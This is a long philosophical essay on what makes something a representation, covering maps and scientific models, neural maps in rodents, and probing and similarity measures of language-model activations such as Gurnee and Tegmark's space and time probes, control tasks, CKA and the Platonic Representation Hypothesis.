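The London Underground's logo and its map both denote the network, but a traveller has no obvious way to use the logo to get from Holborn to Finsbury Park. She can use the map because she takes its dots and lines to denote stations and train services. Contessa calls an inference sound if it is valid and its conclusion is true of the target. The traveller can validly infer from a 1930s map that no direct train runs between Euston and Oxford Circus, but this inference is no longer sound because the Victoria line now connects them. The old map still represents today's network, but it is only partially faithful to it.

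This account explains more than Suárez's does. The passenger with the list of stations can infer that Corley lies between Barton and Denby because she takes the names to denote stations, and the relation "stands between" on the list to denote the relation "lies between" on the line. Her interpretation pairs objects and relations one to one, as an isomorphism does, but the paired relations need not hold among the paired objects. The list could therefore have the stations in the wrong order and still represent the line.

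The account has more trouble with a list that includes a station the company planned but never built. The passenger cannot take that station's name to denote exactly one station on the line, so on a strict reading she has no interpretation, and the list does not represent the line. Frigg and Nguyen report a similar objection from Shech, that Contessa seems to require the relevant objects and properties to exist in the target, though they note that it depends on a very strict reading. On a more lenient reading, it might be enough for her to believe that the station exists, but then whether the list represents the line would depend even more on what she thinks.

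### Inference without denotation

Contessa relies openly on denotation, while Khalifa, Millson and Risjord try to do without denotation, similarity and structural mappings. Since these three define representation in terms of a model's scientifically justified consequences, they have to explain what justifies those consequences without assuming that the model already represents its target.

Their main example is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently applied to predators and their prey:

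dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

As pure mathematics, the equations describe how two quantities change over time. Neither changes if x = γ/δ and y = α/β. Before an ecologist can draw a conclusion about rabbits and lynxes in Canada from this result, the scientific community may have to secure up to five "entitlements".

- Relevance: the model can answer the question she is asking, such as whether the two populations can remain stable.
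- Characterisation: it is biologically plausible to read x as the number of rabbits, y as the number of lynxes, α as the rabbits' growth rate, βxy as the rate at which lynxes eat them, δxy as the growth of the lynx population and γ as the rate at which lynxes die or leave.
- Measurement: if her question calls for numbers, she has justified values for them. Ecologists used the Hudson's Bay Company's records of pelts bought and sold, which show a ten-year cycle.
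- Derivation: the result follows from the model. If α = 0.5, β = 0.01, γ = 0.4 and δ = 0.002, for example, 200 rabbits and 50 lynxes will remain stable.
- No defeaters: no other fact undermines the conclusion, such as an epidemic among the rabbits.

None of these entitlements refers to similarity or a mapping. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord add that telling the ecologist that βxy is similar to the relationship between predator and prey would hardly give her a further reason to accept the conclusion.

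The smuggling objection, as they call it, is that characterisation brings denotation back, because reading x as the number of rabbits in Canada seems to let x denote that number. They reply that characterisation connects x only with words. The words do refer to rabbits, but a theory of scientific models can take linguistic reference for granted.

Following Robert Brandom's treatment of truth, they also deny that "represents" describes a relation between a model and its target. If Hannah says "Cheese is life" and Andrea says that it is true, Andrea endorses what Hannah said without describing a relation between Hannah's sentence and the world. Similarly, they hold that someone who says a model represents its target endorses the inferences that the entitlements justify.

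Sartori argues that denotation is still implicit in the entitlements. Once the ecologist characterises x as a prey population, she has an idealised population with continuous births and a size that need not be a whole number. No real rabbit population fits this description. To judge whether the model is relevant to the rabbits in Canada, or even to recognise that it idealises them, she must already treat it as standing for them. Otherwise she would not know which animals to count or which epidemics could undermine her conclusion.

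Khalifa, Millson and Risjord could answer that the words of her question refer to the Canadian rabbits. But this would only move reference from the model to the language of the question. Frigg and Nguyen also rely on language when they let the Phillips-Newlyn machine denote whatever "Guatemalan economy" denotes, so the two positions are more similar than they appear.

Sartori also raises objections that do not depend on where reference comes from. Cosmologists developed and used the steady-state model of the universe for almost twenty years after 1948 without the justification its predictions needed. The model ruled out the cosmic microwave background, yet it was still a model of the universe after that background was discovered. This case may not be decisive, because the account requires only that some of a model's consequences be justified, and the steady-state model correctly implies that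 the universe expands.

His example of a hammer is harder to answer. People can draw justified conclusions from a hammer about the hand that could hold it and the nails it could hit, but the hammer represents neither. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord might insist that someone has to characterise the hammer's parts, as the ecologist characterised x and y. But characterising the handle as a model of something seems to require treating it as standing for that thing.

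### Users who can already think about the target

All of these accounts require someone who can already think about the target. For Giere, scientists intend to represent a part of the world for a purpose. For Suárez, representational force depends on intended uses, and for Contessa, the user takes the vehicle to denote something. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord's account requires a community that can ask questions about the target in a language it understands. Accounts of graphs and models can assume this ability, since engineers do have thoughts about bridges. But like Callender and Cohen's account, which derives all other representation from mental states, they need another theory to explain why those thoughts are about bridges.

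Chakravartty mentions a case without a user. Some organisms align their migrations with the earth's magnetic poles because the magnetic field affects their internal states. Philosophers sometimes speculate that such states are about the environment merely because of what causes them. Chakravartty sets these aside as special cases, unlike the theories and models that scientists build. If a migrating animal's internal state does represent the direction of the pole, something other than a user's intentions has to explain why.

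## Internal states that have no user

Suárez designed his arguments for scientific representation, not for states that have no user, such as those inside a migrating animal. In 2003 he wrote that a theory of scientific representation need not explain "how humans have evolved the capacity to generate representations", although he called this an "independently interesting issue". In *Neural representations*, Astobiza (2025) quotes the passage and takes up the issue.

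Suárez's arguments are still relevant to brains despite his restriction. An isomorphism between a maze and part of a rat's brain holds in both directions, just as it does between a graph and a bridge. But the usual remedy, adding someone who proposes or intends something, doesn't work for brains. If a neuron's activity represented a place only because an inner reader interpreted it, the reader's own states would need another reader, and so on without end.

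### Imposed and intrinsic representations

Astobiza calls graphs, maps and scale models "imposed" representations because people make them and give them their targets. Patterns of activity in a nervous system are "intrinsic" representations. They arise from the organism's own causal organisation, and other parts of the nervous system respond to them. In the visual cortex, for example, neighbouring neurons respond to light on neighbouring parts of the retina, and in the auditory cortex neurons are arranged by the frequency of sound they respond to.

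Drawing on work by the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Nicholas Shea, Astobiza gives four criteria for an intrinsic structural representation.

- Correspondence: the state preserves the relevant relations in its target.
- Causal link: the target typically causes the state, at least while the organism is learning.
- Decoupling: the organism can use the state when the target is absent, as in memory or planning.
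- Function: other parts of the system use the state to guide behaviour towards the target.

Astobiza accepts that Suárez's arguments work for imposed representations, but he thinks that structural correspondence in brains is often a "mechanistic necessity". He means that nervous systems could not do their job without it, not that it follows from the meaning of "representation". He supports this with Piccinini's argument that nervous systems control complex behaviour with a manageable amount of computation, and that they can do this only by processing structural representations. A sceptic will question the second premise, since a large stock of simple detectors and learned responses might also control complex behaviour.

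He also argues that neuroscientists need models of the brain's actual mechanisms because a doctor cannot prescribe a drug that acts on an "inferential capacity". This is a good reason to want accurate models, but it doesn't explain how the brain represents anything. An accurate model might describe a mechanism that works without resembling anything outside the brain.

### A distorted map in mice

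Much of Astobiza's case rests on recordings from grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at many regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. He claims that disrupting the relations among groups of these cells makes navigation collapse, and cites *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* (Vollan, Gardner and colleagues, 2025). But Vollan and colleagues recorded the cells' activity in rats without disrupting those relations, so their results cannot support the claim.

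A second study bears more directly on the question. Wen, Sorscher and colleagues (2024), in *One-shot entorhinal maps enable flexible navigation in novel environments*, recorded more than 15,000 grid cells in mice running through virtual environments. In one task, the mice learned to lick for water in an unmarked ten-centimetre zone on a two-metre track with four landmarks. The experimenters then moved the landmarks 35 centimetres in two stages and left the reward where it was.

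Before the move, Wen and colleagues fitted a decoder, a statistical procedure that estimates a mouse's position from the activity of its grid cells. After the move, the decoder's estimates became distorted and did not recover, but in fewer than ten trials the mice were licking as accurately as before. In a separate test, the experimenters used a drug to silence the region that contains the grid cells, and the mice performed worse.

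Astobiza says that mice establish a "veridical mapping" after a single exposure to a new environment. Wen and colleagues found that the cells settled into a stable pattern after about one trial, but they describe the pattern as distorted by the landmarks, so that equal distances on the track no longer matched equal distances in the neural pattern. They suggest that the mice coped because a downstream region quickly learned a new response to the distorted pattern. A simulated decoder with a fast learning rule could find the reward after the landmarks moved, but no fixed decoder could.

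The study gives only limited support to the claim that mice need the correspondence to perform well. Silencing the region removed all its activity, not just the correspondence, so we can't tell from this test whether the mice needed the correspondence itself. When the landmarks moved, the correspondence stayed distorted but the mice's performance recovered, so they don't need exact proportions to find the reward. They may still need a looser correspondence, because a downstream region can learn to tell places apart only if the activity differs reliably between them.

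Even a clear result about performance would not settle whether the correspondence is necessary for content. Suppose that scrambling the relations among grid cells made mice lick in the wrong place. The cells' activity might have stopped representing position, or it might have misrepresented it. The same two interpretations apply to the misdrawn map, since drivers who follow it also end up in the wrong place. To decide between them, we need a theory of what gives an internal state its target when nobody has assigned one.

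### Causes, functions and error

The simplest theory is that an internal state denotes whatever causes it. If horses cause a certain state in Ann, that state denotes horses. This relation has a direction and needs no user, like the causal link between fire and smoke.

On dark nights, cows cause the same state in her. We want to say that she has mistaken a cow for a horse. But if the state denotes whatever causes it, it means "horse or cow on a dark night", and it is correct when a cow causes it. Any other apparent error would also count as correct, because whatever causes the state becomes part of what it denotes. Jerry Fodor made this difficulty well known in the 1980s as the disjunction problem. A causal theorist may reply that only causes in good conditions count, but must then define good conditions without saying that they are those in which the state is correct.

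Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan answered the problem by appealing to function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to pump, and an internal state may likewise have a function that it fails to perform. Suppose a foal has a state that makes it run towards large animals. If this behaviour survived because the animals were usually horses, which protected the foals, then the state's function is to guide foals to horses. When a cow causes the state at night, the state fails to perform its function, and this failure is the error that the simple causal theory could not describe.

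Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes three historical processes that Shea thinks can supply the function: natural selection, learning from feedback, and a behaviour's contribution to the survival of the individual that produces it. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to establish or maintain the behaviour, so this history partly fills the role that a user's intentions play for a graph.

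One objection is that history often fits several contents equally well. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, and in the ponds where frogs evolved most of these things were flies, so natural selection could have favoured catching flies, catching food, or snapping at small dark things. Williams reports that Shea answers by asking which property explains why the behaviour survived. Frogs that snapped at small dark things survived because the things were flies or were nutritious, not because they were dark.

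This rules out "small dark thing" but leaves open whether the content is "fly" or "food". Williams mentions both. If only nutrition mattered, a frog makes an error when it catches a fly with no nutritional value, but not when it catches a nutritious beetle. Karen Neander, who also bases content on function, argues for a description closer to what the frog's visual system can detect, such as "small, dark and moving". On her view, a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has seen it correctly. Functions make error possible, but philosophers who rely on them still disagree about which cases are errors.

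A causal theory also has to account for representations of places an animal has never been. Vollan and colleagues found that the position they decoded from a rat's grid cells repeatedly swept outwards from the rat's actual location, alternately to the left and right. When rats ran on raised tracks, the sweeps extended into the empty space beside the track, where no rat had ever stood, so being there could not have caused the activity. A theorist could explain why the activity corresponds to those locations by the cells' relations to one another, since the regular pattern that fits the places a rat has visited continues beyond them.

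### Exploited correspondence

If internal states represent things because the relations among the states resemble relations in the world, we need to say what this resemblance is. In a 2004 paper, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie distinguish two kinds. In first-order resemblance, two things share a property, as a green shoe resembles a leaf. Nobody expects a brain state to resemble a leaf in this way. In second-order resemblance, the relations among one set of things match the relations among another. Neurons need not be near each other to represent places that are near each other, provided that some relation among the neurons matches nearness among the places.

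Second-order resemblance is a structure-preserving mapping, so it is as common as Newman's result implies. O'Brien and Opie therefore also require the resemblance to affect how the organism is disposed to behave towards what it represents. Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) develops such a condition in more detail. In outline, let v₁, …, vₙ be internal states of a system, with a relation R among them, and let x₁, …, xₙ be things in the world, with a relation R′ among them. The system exploits a correspondence between these two structures if and only if three conditions hold.

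1. Mapping: a function f takes each internal state to one of the things, and R(vᵢ, vⱼ) holds exactly when R′(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)) does.
2. Sensitivity: later processing in the system depends on whether R holds between the internal states.
3. Success: the match between R and R′ helps to explain directly how the system succeeds at its tasks.

"Directly" excludes cases where two things match only because both match a third thing, and that third thing explains the success. The system's tasks come from its history, through the three processes that give behaviour its function.

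Williams illustrates the conditions with cases that fail them. Neurons might differ in colour, and their shades might happen to match some relation in the environment. But nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons, so the sensitivity condition fails. The distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to the distances between the patterns, the asteroids do not help explain how the frog catches flies, so the success condition fails.

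The standard example of a correspondence that meets all three conditions involves place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire most when the animal is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other strongly. In a simplified case, a rat knows five places: its nest, a log, a stream, a rock and a food store. The nest adjoins the log and the stream, the log adjoins the rock, and the rock and the stream both adjoin the food store. Two of the rat's place cells excite each other strongly if and only if their places adjoin.

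While the rat is resting in its nest, its brain could find the shortest route to the food as follows.

1. The cell for the food store becomes active.
2. Activity spreads to the cells for the rock and the stream, which it excites strongly.
3. From there, activity spreads to the cells for the log and the nest. It reaches the nest's cell from the stream's cell.
4. The rat sets off for the stream, and reaches the food in two stages. The route by the log and the rock would have taken three.

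The mapping pairs each cell with its place, and strong excitation between cells with adjacency between places. How activity spreads depends on which cells excite each other, so the rat chooses a good route because the two relations match. If the cells for the nest and the rock had excited each other strongly, activity would also have reached the nest's cell from the rock's cell, and the rat might have set off towards a rock it could not reach directly. Williams cites several models of route planning in mammals that use the relations among place cells in this general way, though he presents the cells' role in planning as a hypothesis.

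### Cummins on target and content

Shea uses a system's tasks to help determine what its states represent. Robert Cummins argues in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996) that content should not depend on use in this way. He distinguishes a representation's target, which is what a system is using it to represent on a particular occasion, from its content, which depends on its structure.

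In a chess program, one part has the function of storing the current position of the pieces, so that position is the target of whatever the part stores. If the part stores a pattern isomorphic to a position in which White still has the queen she lost a move ago, the content of the pattern is the position with the queen. The error is the mismatch between that position and the one on the board, and it doesn't require a mapping from the pattern to the actual position.

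This solves the problem of the misdrawn map for accounts based on isomorphism alone, because the target doesn't have to match the vehicle. It resembles Bartels's division between homomorphism and a mechanism that picks the target, but in Cummins's account the function of the part that stores the pattern picks the target. However, content still has the problems of isomorphism. The pattern that matches a chess position also matches any other arrangement with the same structure, such as a suitable arrangement of boats in a harbour. Cummins can say that the target settles which of these matters on a given occasion, but then the explanation of what the program gets wrong depends on use again.

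### The five arguments applied to exploited correspondence

Suárez's argument from variety starts from the many ways in which scientists reason from vehicles to targets. Brains also seem to work in many ways, and Astobiza replies that each brain area may have the form of correspondence that best suits its function. But a cell that fires when a shadow passes overhead has little structure to exploit. The argument therefore counts against a theory on which all internal representation is exploited correspondence. It does not count against Shea's theory, which gives a separate account of states that represent by correlating with something.

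The logical argument fails against exploited correspondence even if the mapping is an isomorphism. Strong excitation among the rat's cells matches adjacency among places, and the match holds in both directions. But the places do not use the match to perform any task, so they do not represent the cells. The cells also match themselves, but this match does not explain how the rat finds food. Astobiza takes the direction of representation from the flow of causes through the brain, from the senses to the muscles. That is not enough, because every stage in the chain has a cause at the stage before, so activity in the visual cortex would represent the retina as readily as it represents a tree.

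A correspondence must tolerate some error to answer the argument from misrepresentation. Suppose a flood cuts the stream off from the food store, but the cells for the two places still excite each other. Strong excitation represents adjacency because of its role in the rat's earlier success, so the cells now falsely represent the two places as adjoining. The mapping condition no longer holds exactly, so Shea's account must require only that the mapping was good enough, over the relevant period, to explain success. How good it has to be is as unclear as the threshold in a similarity account. A network that never contributed to any success would also have no content, so it could not misrepresent anything. Astobiza thinks serious misrepresentation is catastrophic for an organism, but some errors do little harm. A hare that runs from every rustle wastes a little energy, but predators seldom catch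 it.

The non-sufficiency argument relies on accidental matches, which are less of a threat here because an accident like the one involving the asteroids does not explain success. The conditions may still be too weak. The cuts in a door key match the pins in a lock, with deeper cuts for longer pins. The lock responds to the relative depths of the cuts, and the key opens the door because they match the pins. Few people would say that the key represents the lock. Astobiza's criteria seem to exclude it, since a key does not guide anyone's behaviour when the lock is absent. Shea could deny that turning a lock is the right kind of task or that the lock's parts carry out the right kind of processing, but the three conditions as stated include neither restriction.

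If simple detectors represent anything, the non-necessity argument easily defeats the claim that exploited correspondence is necessary for representation. A state with only two values can correlate with the presence of a predator, and an animal can survive because of that correlation. Astobiza makes the more modest claim that correspondence is often necessary for a nervous system to do its job. Suárez's equations and paintings do not refute this claim, since they are not parts of a nervous system, but the recordings from mice do not establish it either.

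### Ramsey's demand

The key and the shadow detector raise the more general question of when a causal process inside a system should be called representation. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey held that anyone who posits internal representations must show that they function recognisably as representations. He called this the job description challenge, and he thought detectors fail it. The firing pin of a gun moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement sets off the cartridge, but we learn nothing by adding that the pin represents the trigger. A neuron that fires in response to a stimulus and produces a reaction might likewise be only one step in a causal chain.

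Ramsey thought structural representations could meet the challenge. If a rat finds its way by means of an internal map, the map stands in for the places, and the map's accuracy explains the rat's success. Alex Morgan explains that Ramsey nevertheless used this idea to argue against the widespread view that thinking essentially involves representations. Ramsey argued that newer theories were replacing the older computational theories of the mind, which posited structural representations.

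Artiga (2026) uses "structuralism" for the view that structural representations are a distinctive and paradigmatic kind of representation because a system exploits a correspondence to accomplish a task. "Distinctive" here means that they work significantly differently from detectors. Artiga doubts that structuralists can use the notion as they want to.

Marco Facchin attacked the same view in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* (2021). He considered Paweł Gładziejewski's account, one of the most demanding available, which requires a state to resemble its target in structure, guide action, be usable in the target's absence, and allow the system to detect its own errors. Facchin argued that some detectors meet all of these requirements. If detectors are merely links in a causal chain, then meeting the requirements does not make a state a representation.

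A thermostat shows why the two kinds are hard to separate. Its metal strip bends further as the room gets warmer, so the order of the bends matches the order of the temperatures, and the heating works properly because of this match. A structuralist can point out that the thermostat fails Shea's sensitivity condition, because the switch responds only to the present bend and never compares one bend with another. But some very simple systems do make comparisons. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* in effect compares the present concentration of a chemical with the concentration a few seconds earlier, and swims on if it has risen. Its internal states match an order of concentrations, its movements depend on how those states compare, and it finds food because of the match.

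One could accept that bacteria have minimal representations. Ramsey would probably reply that the word would then apply too easily to explain anything. Alternatively, one could require that a system be able to run through its internal states when the target is absent, as the rat does when it plans a route from its nest. This seems closer to what people do with maps. Vollan and colleagues found that rats' grid cells produced sweeps during sleep as well as while running. But the sweeps in foraging rats were so regular that they seemed unsuited to choosing a route to a goal, although the researchers did not rule out that training might align them with such routes.

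Activity that continues in the target's absence is therefore not yet evidence that the animal uses that activity as a stand-in for the target. Researchers could test this better by changing which place cells excite each other, without changing each cell's response to its own place, and checking whether the rat takes the route that the new connections favour. This is very difficult in a rat, but researchers can alter the internal states of a language model directly.

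## Correspondences measured in trained networks

Before researchers change a language model's internal states, they usually measure how those states correspond to something else, such as the positions of cities or the states of another model. They can record every unit of an artificial network for any input they choose, which neuroscientists cannot do with a rat's brain. The correspondences they have found are therefore good test cases for the objections to similarity and structural accounts.

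### Activations and probes

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each with thousands of units. When the model processes the word "Paris", each unit in a layer takes a value, and the list of these values is the layer's activation vector for that word. In a layer with only three units, the vector might be (0.2, −1.3, 0.7), a point in three-dimensional space. The activation vector may be a vehicle, and its target might be the city of Paris, the word "Paris" or nothing.

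A probe is a second, much simpler model that researchers train to predict a property from activation vectors. They build one for latitude as follows.

1. They run the names of many places through the language model and record an activation vector for each.
2. They set some of the places aside for testing.
3. For the remaining places, whose latitudes they already know, they choose one weight per unit so that the weighted sum of the activations comes close to the latitude.
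4. They use the same weights to predict the latitudes of the test places.

A common method for step 3 is ridge regression. If each row of A is an activation vector and Y contains the known coordinates, the method finds the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the total squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training places, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Fitting the probe does not change the language model. The procedure measures how well a weighted sum of activations predicts latitude. Concluding that the activations represent latitude requires a further inference.

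### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, applied this method to Meta's Llama-2 language models. Three of their six datasets listed places in the world, in the United States and in New York City. The other three listed historical figures with their years of death; songs, films and books with their release dates; and newspaper headlines with their publication dates. Gurnee and Tegmark probed models that others had already trained to predict text, although Williams describes them as having trained the models on text about places and dates. The results are more surprising because nobody had trained these models to produce coordinates.

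The table below gives the results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. R² is 1 if a probe's predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. The last two columns give the share of names whose predicted positions are closer to a given name's right answer than that name's own prediction is. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Names | Number | R² | Error, normal test | Error, whole block held out |
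|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York places | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The scores rose with model size and through the first half of the layers. Probes that could combine activations non-linearly did hardly any better, so Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models represent space and time linearly. They also allowed for the weaker conclusion that the information is at least linearly decodable, and pointed out that a probe's success does not show that the model uses what the probe detects.

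They raised another problem themselves. Suppose a layer has one unit for each country, which is 1 when the place is in that country and 0 otherwise. A probe with weights of 47 for France, 27 for Egypt and 0 for Kenya will predict a latitude of 47 for Lyon, 27 for Cairo and 0 for Nairobi. These predictions are close to the truth, and over the whole world such a probe could have a high R². But nothing in the activations puts France north of Egypt. The researchers supplied that fact when they trained the probe, and they could have fitted a probe to a map with Kenya at the North Pole equally well using the same activations.

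This is the non-sufficiency argument in a new setting. Newman showed that we can always define a relation with the right structure on a set of the right size, and here training the probe defines that relation. To find out how much of the map came from the probe, Gurnee and Tegmark trained new probes with a whole country left out, then tested them on places in that country. If the activations contained only country membership, these probes would have no basis for locating those places. They did worse than the original probes but much better than chance (last column of the table), except in New York, where leaving out a borough brought the error close to 0.5.

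When a country was left out of training, the probes tended to put it in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the geometry was in the model, and suggested that the probes had memorised how to convert the model's coordinates into human ones. They acknowledged that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features might still explain the results, since a feature for "in West Africa" would help a probe to place Ghana without being trained on it. The probes did much better on left-out decades than on left-out places, but this is a weaker test, because a left-out decade usually lies between two that were in the training data.

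### Control tasks

Leaving out countries deals with one way that a result can come from the probe rather than the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more general check. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each distinct word was randomly assigned a part of speech, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it occurred. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising an answer for each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

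On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real labels right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer got 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real labels, but the second could have learned almost any labelling. On ELMo's second layer, linear probes were slightly less accurate (96.6 per cent) but more selective (31.4 points).

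A control task is useful only to the extent that it matches the suspected shortcut. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), an earlier study of geography in language models, shuffled the target values ten times. This shows whether a probe has found anything, but it destroys information about both countries and distances, so it can't show which of them the probe used. A better control for reliance on countries would move whole countries to random positions and keep the places within each country together. If a probe fitted the scrambled map nearly as well as the real one, most of its success would come from country membership.

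*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls designed to rule out a specific shortcut. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Against the second control, all fifty probes at the main layers had positive selectivity, meaning they scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average difference was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

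*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises selectivity, questioning the assumption that success on a random task must come entirely from the probe. Activations usually identify the word, which is the information a probe needs to look up a memorised label. One probe in the study scored 74.48 per cent on random parts of speech, which made it look like the least selective, although another of the study's tests suggested the opposite.

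A high selectivity score makes memorisation a less likely explanation for a probe's success. But a layer could carry information about a property that no later layer responds to, and a control task would not detect this. Some researchers therefore infer too much from high selectivity. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), for example, says it indicates that a probe succeeds because the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

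### Comparing whole similarity structures

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing activations without training a probe. In representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, they record a system's activity for each of several inputs and tabulate how much it differs between each pair of inputs. They then do the same for a second system and check whether the two tables correlate. *Representational geometry* explains that this removes the need to match individual neurons in one system with units in another.

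Representational similarity analysis measures second-order resemblance directly. In a study that Williams discusses, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared three language models' activations for colour words with a standard map of how people perceive colours. Similar colours tended to have similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant. The match doesn't settle whether the activations are about colours. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* says that researchers interpret the pattern of activity that goes with a stimulus as its representation, so they have already decided what the patterns are about before they compare any tables of similarities.

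Another popular measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. Let K be a table of the similarities between n inputs in one network, and L the corresponding table for another. Then

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

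where H is a matrix that subtracts averages, and tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. HSIC measures how far the two tables vary together, and dividing by the square root puts the score between 0 and 1.

Suppose that each network has a single unit, and that we measure the similarity of two inputs by multiplying their activations. For three inputs, the first network's activations are −1, 0 and 1, and the second's are −2, 1 and 1. In this simple case, CKA is the squared sum of the products divided by the product of the sums of squares:

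(2 + 0 + 1)² / (2 × 6) = 0.75

Swapping the networks gives 0.75 again. Swapping never changes the score, because tr(KHLH) equals tr(LHKH) and the order of the factors under the square root does not matter. A network compared with itself scores 1, since the numerator and denominator are then both HSIC(K, K).

CKA is symmetric and reflexive, so the logical argument against isomorphism also applies to it. A high CKA score between two systems is therefore not enough to make one represent the other.

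CKA is also only loosely related to what a network does. Suppose two units in a layer vary equally and are uncorrelated. If we multiply the first unit's activations by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network's output stays the same, but the CKA between the old and new activations is only 0.71. Kornblith and colleagues knew that changes of this kind can leave the output intact. They did not want a measure that ignored all such changes, because it would give the same score to every layer with at least as many units as there are inputs.

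### Convergence between models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It compares 78 vision models and finds that those that solved more tasks in a standard benchmark resembled each other more. It also compares vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to match the vision models more closely.

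Huh and colleagues measured the overlap between nearest neighbours. For a picture of a lighthouse, they found the pictures with the closest activations in the vision model, and for its caption, the captions with the closest activations in the language model. They then counted how many picture–caption pairs appeared on both lists. With lists of ten, the highest average overlap was 0.16, or fewer than two pairs in ten. They left open whether this was strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with a lot still to explain.

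To get from overlapping neighbours to a model of reality, they relied on a mathematical argument about an idealised world of separate events. Some learning methods place two observations a and b so that their similarity is

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur close together and c is a constant. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either, then pictures, captions and events all have the same probabilities of occurring together. A vision model and a language model will then arrive at the same similarities. Huh and colleagues accepted that real captions leave things out, and found that more detailed captions led to better alignment.

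The argument would explain why the match is not an accident. But it also makes it harder to tell what the language model represents. In the idealised world, captions have the same pattern of co-occurrence as events, so a model that matches one also matches the other. The match therefore could not show that the model's states are about events rather than captions.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later disputed the measurements too, showing in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that wider networks can get higher CKA scores even when their activations are unrelated. Deeper networks also tend to score higher, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and more layers mean more chances of a lucky match. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions, recorded the scores that arose by chance, and counted only what exceeded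 them.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned pictures. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the quality of the language model from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. With 1,024 pictures and lists of ten neighbours, the overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so an overlap of 0.16 is low but above chance. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

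Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend in CKA when researchers apply it to the best match over all layers, so convergence on a larger scale remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but reports that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

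*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports the most awkward result for anyone who infers representation from these scores. Language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, whereas trained models had 0.612. Untrained models have learned nothing about the world, so a high score can come from their shared design. The result shows that agreement between models is poor evidence of a common target, but it does not refute Huh and colleagues, whose claim is about how trained models change as they improve. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that without a criterion for what fixes a state's content, the hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlation for representation.

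### Directions, circles and other shapes

Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to look for a direction in the space of activations along which latitude or time increases. Some properties do not fit on a line, although many researchers suspected that all of a language model's representations take this form. If we place the days of the week on a line from Monday to Sunday, Sunday and Monday are at opposite ends, even though Monday follows Sunday.

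In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the early language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange their activations for the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same for the months. To rule out circles that only combine simpler features, they called a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or, roughly, never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts of a feature for places, and breeds of dog might be parts that never occur together. By their tests, the circle of weekdays was hard to split in either way. They call such features non-linear only because they need more than one dimension, and the circle still lies in a flat plane.

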